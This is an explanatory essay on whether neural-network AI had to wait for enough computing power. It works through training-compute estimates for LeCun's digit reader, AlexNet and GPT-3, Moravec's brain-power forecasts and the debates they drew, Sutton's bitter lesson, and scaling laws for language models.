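# Did neural-network AI have to wait for enough computing power?

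## The question and the measures it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote for it. Researchers proposed such networks in the 1940s and 1950s, and by the late 1980s they were training them by roughly the method that engineers use today. Yet neural networks came to dominate artificial intelligence only after 2012. A common explanation is that the method had to wait for faster computers or, in one version, for computers approaching the power of a brain. People who accept this explanation tend to expect that AI will gain other abilities once computers are powerful enough.

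In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) described a network that read the handwritten digits of US postal codes. Twenty-three years later, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported on AlexNet, a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, the main competition in image recognition, their entry's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. According to *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history in the newsletter Understanding AI, AlexNet differed little in structure from the networks LeCun built in the 1990s but was far larger.

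### How a network learns

The basic unit of a network, which researchers call a neuron by loose analogy with the brain, is a small formula. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple curve. The neurons sit in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Every later layer receives the outputs of the layer before it, and the last one produces the answer, such as ten scores, one for each digit. The weights and a few similar constants are the network's parameters. Writers often compare a parameter with a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells.

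Training is the search for good parameter values, usually starting from random ones. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps with one example after another, thousands or billions of times. The right direction is hard to find for a parameter deep inside the network, because its effect on the answer passes through all the later layers. In the 1960s nobody knew an efficient way to find it. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus. The program works out how the error depends on the last layer's weights, uses that result to do the same for the layer before, and continues back to the input, so that one backward sweep gives the correction for every parameter.

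The digit reader and AlexNet are both convolutional networks. In such a network, each neuron in the early layers receives input from only a small patch of the image, and the network uses the same weights at every position, so a detector for a pen stroke in one corner also works in the others. Sharing weights reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of arithmetic, because the computer still has to apply the weights at each position.

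### Counting computation

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The amount of work in a computation is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A machine that runs at 10¹² FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in a day. A slower machine can do the same work by running for longer, or several can share it. Older writing on hardware and AI, including the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecasts comparing computers with brains, gives speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. MIPS convert only roughly into FLOP/s, because many instructions do no arithmetic on decimal numbers.

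The total that it takes to train a model once is its training compute. For language models a short rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The training example here is a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Running the network forward takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward sweep takes about 4. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI, estimates 3 × 10²³.

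Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. To produce one token, GPT-3 needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 × 175 billion FLOP. A machine that sustained 10¹³ FLOP/s would need a thousand years to train GPT-3, but it could generate nearly thirty tokens a second with the trained model, which is faster than most people read.

The imbalance already existed in 1989. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues reported in a companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, that a smaller digit reader took about three days to train on a Sun workstation. Once trained, it classified more than 30 digits a second on a signal-processing board in a personal computer.

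For convolutional networks, the rule must use the number of connections instead of the number of parameters, because each weight is used at many positions. The slimmer digit reader had only 2,578 parameters but 98,442 connections. Its training went through 9,840 images 30 times, which comes to about 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and, based on its layer sizes, some 720 million connections. Its training went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, for a total near 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is 2.7 million times the digit reader's total, yet training took five to six days, compared with three for the digit reader. The workstation that trained the digit reader ran at roughly 700,000 FLOP/s and AlexNet's two graphics cards together at about 10¹² FLOP/s, which accounts for almost all of the difference in computation.

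### From the perceptron to the models of 2026

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, a simple network with one layer of trainable neurons, in 1958. Such networks could do little, and interest faded in the 1960s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known, though others had found it before them. By the mid-1990s banks were processing cheques with Yann LeCun's networks. But attempts to process larger and more complex images went badly, and many researchers moved to other methods. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, places this second "winter" between 1990 and 2010 and finds it puzzling that researchers left the field without any great controversy.

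AlexNet appeared in 2012, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that training Grok 4, at one time the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10²⁶. By November 2026 the leading models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, and has doubled about every 6 months since then. The earlier figure is based on only 19 systems, and the doubling time could be anywhere from 17 to 29 months. Even so, it is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. This suggests that researchers spent about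 the same amount on each system over those decades, and that training compute grew because chips improved.

Better chips alone cannot explain the faster growth in training compute since 2010. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Multiplied together, these rates give a little over 5, so higher spending accounts for most of the recent growth. Part of that money pays for longer training runs, which Epoch AI finds are growing 1.4-fold a year in length. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

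Training compute at the frontier has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Counting from GPT-3, that would put the largest runs of 2026 at around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though this is an extrapolation and the climb has been uneven. Each GPT model used to be about a hundred times larger than the last until GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025, as the news site Transformer noted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

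Sevilla and colleagues find that training compute began to grow faster around 2010, just when neural networks began to succeed, but they see no sudden jump. At the old pace, training compute would have grown about 14,000-fold between 1989 and 2012. From the slimmer digit reader to AlexNet, it grew by a factor almost 200 times larger. Understanding AI estimates that AlexNet's graphics cards trained it hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would have, which is about the size of the excess. This compares only two systems, but the match suggests that AlexNet owed a good deal to the switch from ordinary processors to graphics chips, on top of the steady improvement of chips in general. The switch was possible earlier, since researchers had trained convolutional networks on graphics chips by 2006.

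A hardware overhang is a situation in which enough computing power for an ability exists before anyone uses it that way. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the whole field was in one between 2010 and 2018, when experiments were small for the available machines and could grow quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP. Beyond that, developers needed large dedicated clusters, and growth at the frontier slowed.

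### What waiting for computing power can mean

The claim that neural networks waited for computing power may mean that no affordable machine could run a capable one. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, built a machine with 40 artificial neurons in 1951 and hoped that a big enough network might learn to picture things for itself. In an interview that Liu reproduces, he recalled deciding that either the idea was bad or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, and a machine that size was out of reach. If running the network is the obstacle, the machine needs enough speed, and enough memory to hold the network. The brain is an obvious yardstick because it is a working example of what a capable network has to do each second.

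A machine may also be fast enough to run a network but far too slow to train it. The signal-processing board that ran the slimmer digit reader could perform at most 12.5 million multiply-and-add steps a second. With enough memory, which it lacked, it could have classified a photograph with AlexNet in about a minute, but training AlexNet would have taken about 600 years. Whether training is feasible depends on the total computation it needs. The brain is a less obvious guide to that total, because we can't tell from a brain's speed how much computation it took to form. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton ran into this limit in training. They could make AlexNet only as large as the memory of their graphics cards (GPUs) and the training time they would accept allowed, and they expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

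Researchers also need computing power for runs that fail, because they can only find out by trying how many layers a network should have, how large the corrections should be and which curve its neurons should use. Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google, was a graduate student at Berkeley when Hinton came to speak there in about 1981. Norvig and some fellow students then programmed a network of their own. On its first real problem it ran overnight and for another day without settling on a solution, and they went back to their old methods. In the interview that Liu quotes, Norvig guessed that the run would probably have taken five seconds on today's computers. He was recalling events from forty years earlier, and the program may have had other faults. But when each attempt takes two days, it is hard to tell a bad idea from a programming error or a run that needed another week.

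AlexNet's developers had a version of the same problem. They gave their neurons a simpler activation function than the traditional one, which made training six times faster in a test on a small network. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet without this change. Figures for training compute leave out such experiments. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final run of each system because papers seldom report the trial runs, so finding a method may have taken many times the computation shown in their tables. Epoch AI has begun to estimate the total computing used by today's companies, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers research as well as training and running models.

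Each kind of wait would have ended at a different time. If the obstacle was running a trained network, success should have come once affordable machines reached a certain speed. If the obstacle was training, success should have come once someone could pay for all the computation needed over some weeks or months, so a rich laboratory could have succeeded years before a poor one. A shortage of computing for experiments would have lasted longer than either, and cheap machines on many desks would have done more to end it than a few supercomputers.

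Shortages of methods, software or money could have caused the same delay. Backpropagation had to become common knowledge, and AlexNet relied on several later inventions besides its new curve. Norvig's group had no software to download and wrote everything from scratch. The chip maker Nvidia didn't announce CUDA, which let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation, until 2006. Money is harder to separate from computing power, because a larger budget would have bought more of it at any date.

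The strongest rival explanation for the delay is a lack of data. In 2017, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that the deep networks of the 1980s had needed far more labelled examples as well as far more computation. They called ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group had published in 2009, the "essential missing ingredient". According to Understanding AI, even with a big enough supercomputer in the early 1990s, LeCun would not have had enough images to train a network of AlexNet's size.

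## The view that AI had to wait for computers on the scale of a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for three decades that AI had to wait for computers as powerful as a brain. In the early 1970s he was a Stanford student working on computer vision with two cameras. The laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to do even simple versions of this in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short history of his own forecasts, Moravec recalled that his conclusion contradicted the field's orthodoxy. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

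### The case for raw power

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec argued that intelligence could not be so hard to build, since evolution had produced something like it along several separate lines, including octopuses, birds and mammals. He compared AI with flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but inventors struggled while their engines were too weak for their weight. He wrote that even a shingle will fly with enough power, and that it is easier to refine the aerodynamics after building some bad aeroplanes. In the same way, researchers with fast machines could try inefficient methods and improve the best of them, while researchers without them had to look for efficient methods that might not exist.

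Moravec began his estimate of the shortfall with vision. Subtracting the local average from each point of an image is a simple operation that brings out detail. On the PDP-10 it took at least 10 seconds for a picture of 256 × 256 points, so a picture of a million points would have taken 160 seconds. The human visual system handles ten images a second, and Moravec reckoned that each goes through about a thousand such operations, which makes 10,000 a second. The computer was therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. He cut this to 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. In a separate calculation, based on how often 40 billion neurons could switch on or off, he estimated that the whole nervous system had about a million times the computing power of the PDP-10.

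Moravec thought this gap could close in about ten years. A small computer somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 cost $1,000, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, which would bring the total down to a million dollars. He thought other researchers ignored the shortage partly out of wishful thinking and partly because they might lose their funding if they admitted it. Some also wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with a few deep laws to discover, and looked down on problems of scale.

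*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is an unsigned reply that survives in a file labelled with McCarthy's initials. It says there is no guarantee that the field's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and that the computers of the time might manage it if programmed well enough. It allows that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

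The same reply contains a test based on Moravec's own figures. By those figures, the PDP-10 needed about 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to process one large image completely, and he had already used several times that much computer time. A demonstration, unlike a robot, doesn't have to run in real time, so if a brute-force method of seeing existed, he could have shown it working on one picture. This is a good argument against the claim that the methods were already known. It is weaker against the claim that researchers needed computing power to find them, because each attempt would have taken two days, the same delay that later defeated Norvig's group at Berkeley.

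Moravec never accepted the idea that existing machines were powerful enough for AI. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he granted that it could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

### From the retina to the whole brain

By the 1990s Moravec had moved from counting switches to comparing functions. He looked for a piece of the nervous system whose job was well understood and for which engineers had written a program that did the same job. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It does some processing of its own before it sends signals to the brain, picking out edges and movement at about a million places in the image, some ten times a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he reported that robot vision programs needed about 100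 instructions for each such detection. The rest is multiplication:

1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image

100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the brain's volume divided by the retina's) = 100 million MIPS for the brain

This method has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know how neurons compute. When one commentator objected that structures inside each cell might increase the brain's power a hundredfold, Moravec could answer that the comparison already included them, because any processing inside the retina's cells contributes to the output that the program matches.

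The last factor is the weakest. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to be 100,000, the retina would have to cover only 0.3 square centimetres. Anatomists usually give an area of about 11 square centimetres and an average thickness of roughly a quarter of a millimetre. With those figures, the brain is only about 5,500 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls from 100 million MIPS to about 5.5 million.

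An error of this size has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. Moravec believed that computers were doubling in power every year, and at that rate a factor of 18 shifts the date by about four years. If they doubled only every two years, the shift would be a little over eight years. Any forecast that compares a brain's power with exponentially growing hardware can therefore turn a rough figure for the brain into a fairly narrow range of dates for the hardware. In the 2004 history, Moravec wrote that his estimate of the brain's power rose from 10¹² operations per second in 1974 to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ (100 million MIPS) in the 1990s.

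The neuroscience researcher Anders Sandberg questioned the use of volume in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange between Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson and several others. He wrote that the retina is a flat, highly specialised tissue while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, so equal volumes of the two may not compute at the same rate. He estimated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would make it worth 1 to 10 million MIPS. He concluded that Moravec's number might be too small, but his ratio implies that it was too large. He also made an estimate from the cortex, which he took to consist of about 100 million columns of cells, with 10¹⁴ links between them that each carry 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, this comes to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

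Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons. A large neuron uses as much of the body's resources as two neurons half its size, so evolution should get the most computation out of each unit of volume, however it divides the tissue into cells. He admitted that his estimate was too high if the retina is unusually efficient, which it might be because vision is so important and the tissue has to be thin. But evolution might have done better elsewhere in the brain, without those constraints, in which case his estimate was too low. He rejected counting signals altogether because the final result matters, "not the fuss in doing it", although he had counted much the same thing himself in 1976. The estimates in the exchange ranged from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a gap that computing power would take 13 years to cross if it doubled every year. Later estimates of the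 brain's computing power also differ widely.

The figure of 100 million MIPS is the speed needed to run a very efficient humanlike program, not to train one. It amounts to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec thought too little to simulate a real neuron but enough to imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together. The manufacturer would train the program on factory supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, and copy the results into every robot.

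He expected supercomputers to pass his threshold of 100 million MIPS within about a decade of 1998, but thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. Humanlike machines would make economic sense when their computers cost about $1,000, which he expected to happen before 2030. His account implies a hardware overhang of some twenty years, during which powerful enough machines would exist but be used for physics and other work.

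### The ladder of abilities

In Moravec's view, each increase in computer power brought a new group of abilities within reach, and robot vision had already achieved the first of these. He did not expect AI to stand still until computers reached the human level and then leap forward. The first five rows below come from his 1998 paper's account of thirty years of computer vision, and the last two from its discussion of chess and the brain.

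| Computer power | Ability | Evidence in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line or a white spot | Working programs |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow less predictable features, such as roads | Long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle |
| 1,000 MIPS | Rough awareness of space in three dimensions | Stereo vision programs, including Moravec's |
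| 10,000 MIPS | Find solid objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |
| 3 million MIPS | World-champion chess | Deep Blue |
| 100 million MIPS | Human behaviour in general | The retina calculation |

The fifth row shows how he could estimate what computers faster than those of the day would make possible. A program that takes an hour at 10 MIPS would take 3.6 seconds at 10,000 MIPS, fast enough to be useful in a robot. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with an animal, because the program already exists and only needs a faster computer.

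Programming methods also changed as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were those experts had trimmed by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with many hypotheses, and it had so many adjustable values that learning set them better than a programmer could. Moravec saw this change in programs that read printed text. Those of the late 1980s ran on 10-MIPS machines and used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples came after computers reached 100 MIPS. LeCun's digit reader does not fit this pattern well, because it learned its own detectors in 1989, though only after days of training.

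Moravec also compared levels of computing power to animals. He equated each neuron with 1,000 instructions per second, so a 100-MIPS robot such as Navlab matched a housefly with 100,000 neurons. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he had compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates and expected a thousandfold increase in computer power to give robots the senses and movement of a reptile.

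Moravec used chess to check his retina calculation. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second with specialised chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's speed, or roughly 1/30 of Moravec's figure for a human. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best player ever, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and took the near-even match as support for the calculation.

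This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the machine had reached his level with a tenth or a thousandth of the computing power estimated for a brain, that fraction might have sounded just as reasonable. The check does rule out some very low estimates. If a brain's capacity were 5.5 million MIPS, for example, Kasparov would have had to use more than half of it efficiently to play chess. But the check also takes Deep Blue's search method as the standard, and a better program could have played as well with less computation.

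### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990, although computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. This seems to contradict the view that abilities follow computer power, but Moravec answered that AI researchers had not benefited from the improvement. The power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS over those three decades.

In *Power and Presence* (1998), he explained how this could happen. In the mid-1960s, generous defence funding after the launch of Sputnik gave AI researchers access to $10 million machines. They had to make do with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. A dollar bought more computing power over time, but the move to cheaper machines roughly cancelled this gain. More researchers were also sharing the money. By 1990 a personal computer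 provided 1 MIPS for about $1,000, and AI researchers could hardly move to anything cheaper.

According to Moravec, the power available to individual programs doubled every year after that, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Within a few years machines were reading text and recognising speech, and robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across the country. Moravec thought that chess, where progress had been steady all along, was an exception that supported his argument. Computer companies had lent their largest machines to chess programmers for the publicity, so chess never went through the long freeze in computing power.

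The timing fits well, but Moravec's flat line is hard to reconcile with the growth that Sevilla and colleagues found. At the pace they found before 2010, training compute would have grown about 260,000-fold in thirty years. Part of the difference may be that they measured total computation and Moravec measured speed. Researchers with their own workstations can run them for days, which few could do on a shared mainframe, so training compute can rise while speed stays the same. The results may also differ because Moravec had ordinary laboratories in mind, while Sevilla and colleagues studied milestones, which tend to come from unusual projects, some of which had unusual machines.

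### Who sets the pace

Hanson raised this point in 1998, asking whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the best computer any AI researcher had. If it depended on the median, the field could speed up by dismissing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would recommend that. If it depended on the best machine, Moravec had to show what the best machine was each year, which his 1-MIPS history did not do.

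Moravec replied that almost nobody in AI had anything much better. All the money spent on AI over decades would not have bought and maintained a serious supercomputer, and the few that existed were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Some laboratories did receive a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors. During a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot program onto one with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk.

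Moravec calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would make each of them 100 times better equipped, equivalent to about seven years of progress in hardware. But he thought the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the plan would still work by Moravec's own logic, since a tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers gives each of them ten times as much.

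Moravec responded with a small model. A researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation provides 100 MIPS in year 1, and the price of computing halves every year. Full AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase, which takes about 20 doublings. With 1,000 researchers, each on an ordinary workstation, AI arrives in year 20. If the field dismisses 7/8 of them and shares their computers among the remaining 125, each has eight times the power. That is a gain of three doublings, so AI arrives in year 17. The last column below, which is not in Moravec's model, multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years to show how much work they would have time for.

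| Researchers | Computing for each | AI arrives | Researcher-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation's worth | Year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | Year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | Year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | Year 14 | 140 |

In the model, spending on computers stays at $100 million a year and the saved salaries go unspent. If the 125 remaining researchers also spent those salaries on computing, each would have 15 times the original power instead of 8, and AI would arrive about a year earlier. Extra money saves little time in either case, because every doubling of a researcher's budget shortens the wait by only one year. That explains why Moravec was content to keep "hacking patiently" instead of campaigning for a crash programme.

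But the arrival dates depend only on the hardware. Moravec assumed that the remaining researchers would still make all the necessary discoveries, and the table shows how demanding that condition is. If AI takes 20,000 researcher-years of work, 125 people need 160 years, whatever computers they have. Moravec himself did not believe in the extreme case, because he thought discovery depends on luck and ten researchers would have too few chances. Hanson replied that a complete model would need a production function, a formula for the rate of successful trials given the number of researchers and the power of their machines. Without one, the model allows for stopping all research immediately and hiring millions of people on the day the hardware becomes cheap enough.

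By then Moravec had conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers. He maintained only that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances". This claim is more defensible than a fixed link between MIPS and ability, but it is harder to test because it applies only while ideas and researchers keep up with the hardware.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of evidence. Chess, vision, speech and handwriting had improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they seemed to depend on computing power. They had chosen problems in which a program seemed to be limited by how much it knew. If they were right, Moravec had sampled only the fields where his thesis was bound to hold. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to skim off the conscious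 surface of thought, when most intelligence is unconscious and requires both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help to acquire that knowledge, and Moravec did not answer directly. Language models have since acquired much of it through training, which required text as well as a vast amount of computation.

In the same exchange, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch reminded Moravec that Japan's Fifth Generation programme of the 1980s had relied on speed. It had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, but little came of it. Moravec replied that a mouse's brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a human's, yet nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, and AI's computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. Duch had granted only that scale was necessary,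 and Moravec's reply is a fair defence of that claim.

Moravec predicted when hardware would be sufficient for humanlike AI of some kind, but not that neural networks would be the method that used it. He told Sandberg that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed "much superior for robots". The brain has to work with masses of very slow components, he wrote, whereas a robot has fast processors that do one thing after another and so has a wider choice of designs. He also did not foresee what kind of chip neural networks would run on. When another commentator suggested adding programmable special-purpose chips to ordinary computers, Moravec named graphics hardware, which AlexNet ran on fourteen years later, as an example of the approach but thought its advantage might be "fleeting".

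### Later versions

Others have since applied the argument to neural networks. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Switzerland trained large, plain networks on graphics cards in 2010, dates many of the basic ideas of deep learning to about 1990 and argues that cheap computing later made them practical.

Jacob Cannell, in *Magna Alta Doctrina*, credits Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil with seeing decades in advance that hardware was the main constraint. He also claims that researchers had found most of the necessary learning algorithms long ago and only had to refine and scale them. He counts Moravec among the inspirations of the "connectivists", who expected AI to come from brain-like learning. That description fits Moravec's predictions about timing but not the designs he preferred for robots.

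Cannell also argues that faster machines should have helped neural networks more than other methods. In a deep network, many functions share the same intermediate results, so the computer can test a huge number of candidate solutions without calculating each one from scratch. Most methods that search through programs or imitate evolution don't share results this way, he writes, and would gain less from the same hardware. But in his own account of training, the word "refine" covers a lot. The basic method easily breaks down when numbers in different parts of the network differ greatly in scale, and researchers only later found reliable ways to keep them in balance.

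Cannell has also changed the measure from a brain's speed to the total computation it uses to learn. This accounts for training, which Moravec's estimate left out because it covered only running a program. Cannell multiplies the operations a brain performs each second by the seconds it takes to mature, which gives a figure comparable with training compute. A honey bee has about a billion synapses. If each works 100 times a second for the million seconds or so that a bee takes to mature, the total is 10¹⁷ operations. AlexNet's training compute was about five times that, which puts it near the bee on this scale.

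The researcher Samuel Albanie calls this outlook "the compute theory of everything", a name that MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything* traces to his annual letter. In a passage reproduced by New Savanna (2026), Albanie describes spending months at Oxford designing special network structures for vision. In early 2021, a simpler system with far more training compute beat them. He then found that Moravec had set out the principle in 1976. Albanie's story is about the amount of computation used in training and doesn't involve matching the brain.

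In an online discussion of such forecasts, Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, allowed for Hanson's missing production function by treating progress as the product of computing power, human research and time. More computing power helps directly, by making programs better, and indirectly, by allowing more experiments. Shulman gives computing power the largest role because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few.

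He has also replaced the single threshold with probabilities across a range. In a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he reasoned that human-level AI was very unlikely to need less computation than a small part of an insect's brain performs, though computers such as calculators can do some narrow tasks with far less than a brain uses. He also reasoned that it should not need more than a brute-force repetition of evolution with a few obvious savings. In the 2000s, with no better information, he would have spread his expectations fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between, with some weight on each of 10²⁵, 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations.

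On this view, the chance of success in a given year depends on how fast developers increase training compute. If the odds are spread evenly from 10²⁵ to 10³⁵ FLOP, each tenfold increase carries a 10% chance. At the pace before 2010, a tenfold increase took five and a half years, so the chance would be about 2% a year. At the pace that Sevilla and colleagues found after 2010, it took 20 months, which raises the chance to about 6% a year. The even spread is only a starting assumption, and Shulman would have adjusted it for what he could see. In 2005 nothing looked close to human-level AI, so he would have lowered the odds for the next five or ten years.

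## The view that ability rises steadily with computation

Shulman still looks for the level of computation at which human-level AI becomes likely, even though he spreads his guesses over ten orders of magnitude. Others who give computation the main role set no such level. They think networks improve with every increase in computation and that nothing special happens at the scale of a brain.

### The bitter lesson

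Rich Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. He reasoned that the available computers hardly change during a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add what experts know. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, but the added knowledge makes the program complicated and harder to scale up. Sutton names search, such as looking ahead through possible moves in a game, and learning as two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computation.

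Sutton supports this with four cases. In chess, Deep Blue won in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. By Sutton's account, statistical programs that did much more computation beat those based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

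Hanson's objection to Moravec applies here too, since Sutton chose his cases in hindsight from fields where relying on computation had succeeded. He leaves out the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. The successful methods also used some human knowledge. Sutton grants that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. The essay contains no measurements, so readers can't use it to estimate how much ten times the computation would improve results.

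### How error falls as computation grows

Scaling laws describe how error changes with scale in particular kinds of network. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues found regular relations between error and scale in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI studied the Transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

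Kaplan and colleagues measured error by loss. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a long text. A model with a loss of L is as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely tokens. Giving the same probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in their vocabulary results in a loss of 10.8.

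When a developer divides the computation well between the size of the model and the length of training, their formula for the loss is:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.050) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much computation, or about a million times. For GPT-3's training compute, the formula gives a loss of about 1.76, equivalent to a choice among six equally likely tokens. The network's depth and width made little difference as long as the number of parameters stayed the same.

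The loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore added a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model, and the second term is the reducible loss. The measured values of α were between 0.10 and 0.19 for images, video and mathematics problems. Even the largest language models of the time had losses too far above L∞ for its value to be estimated. The 11% is therefore a cut in the whole loss, and the reducible part falls by a larger percentage.

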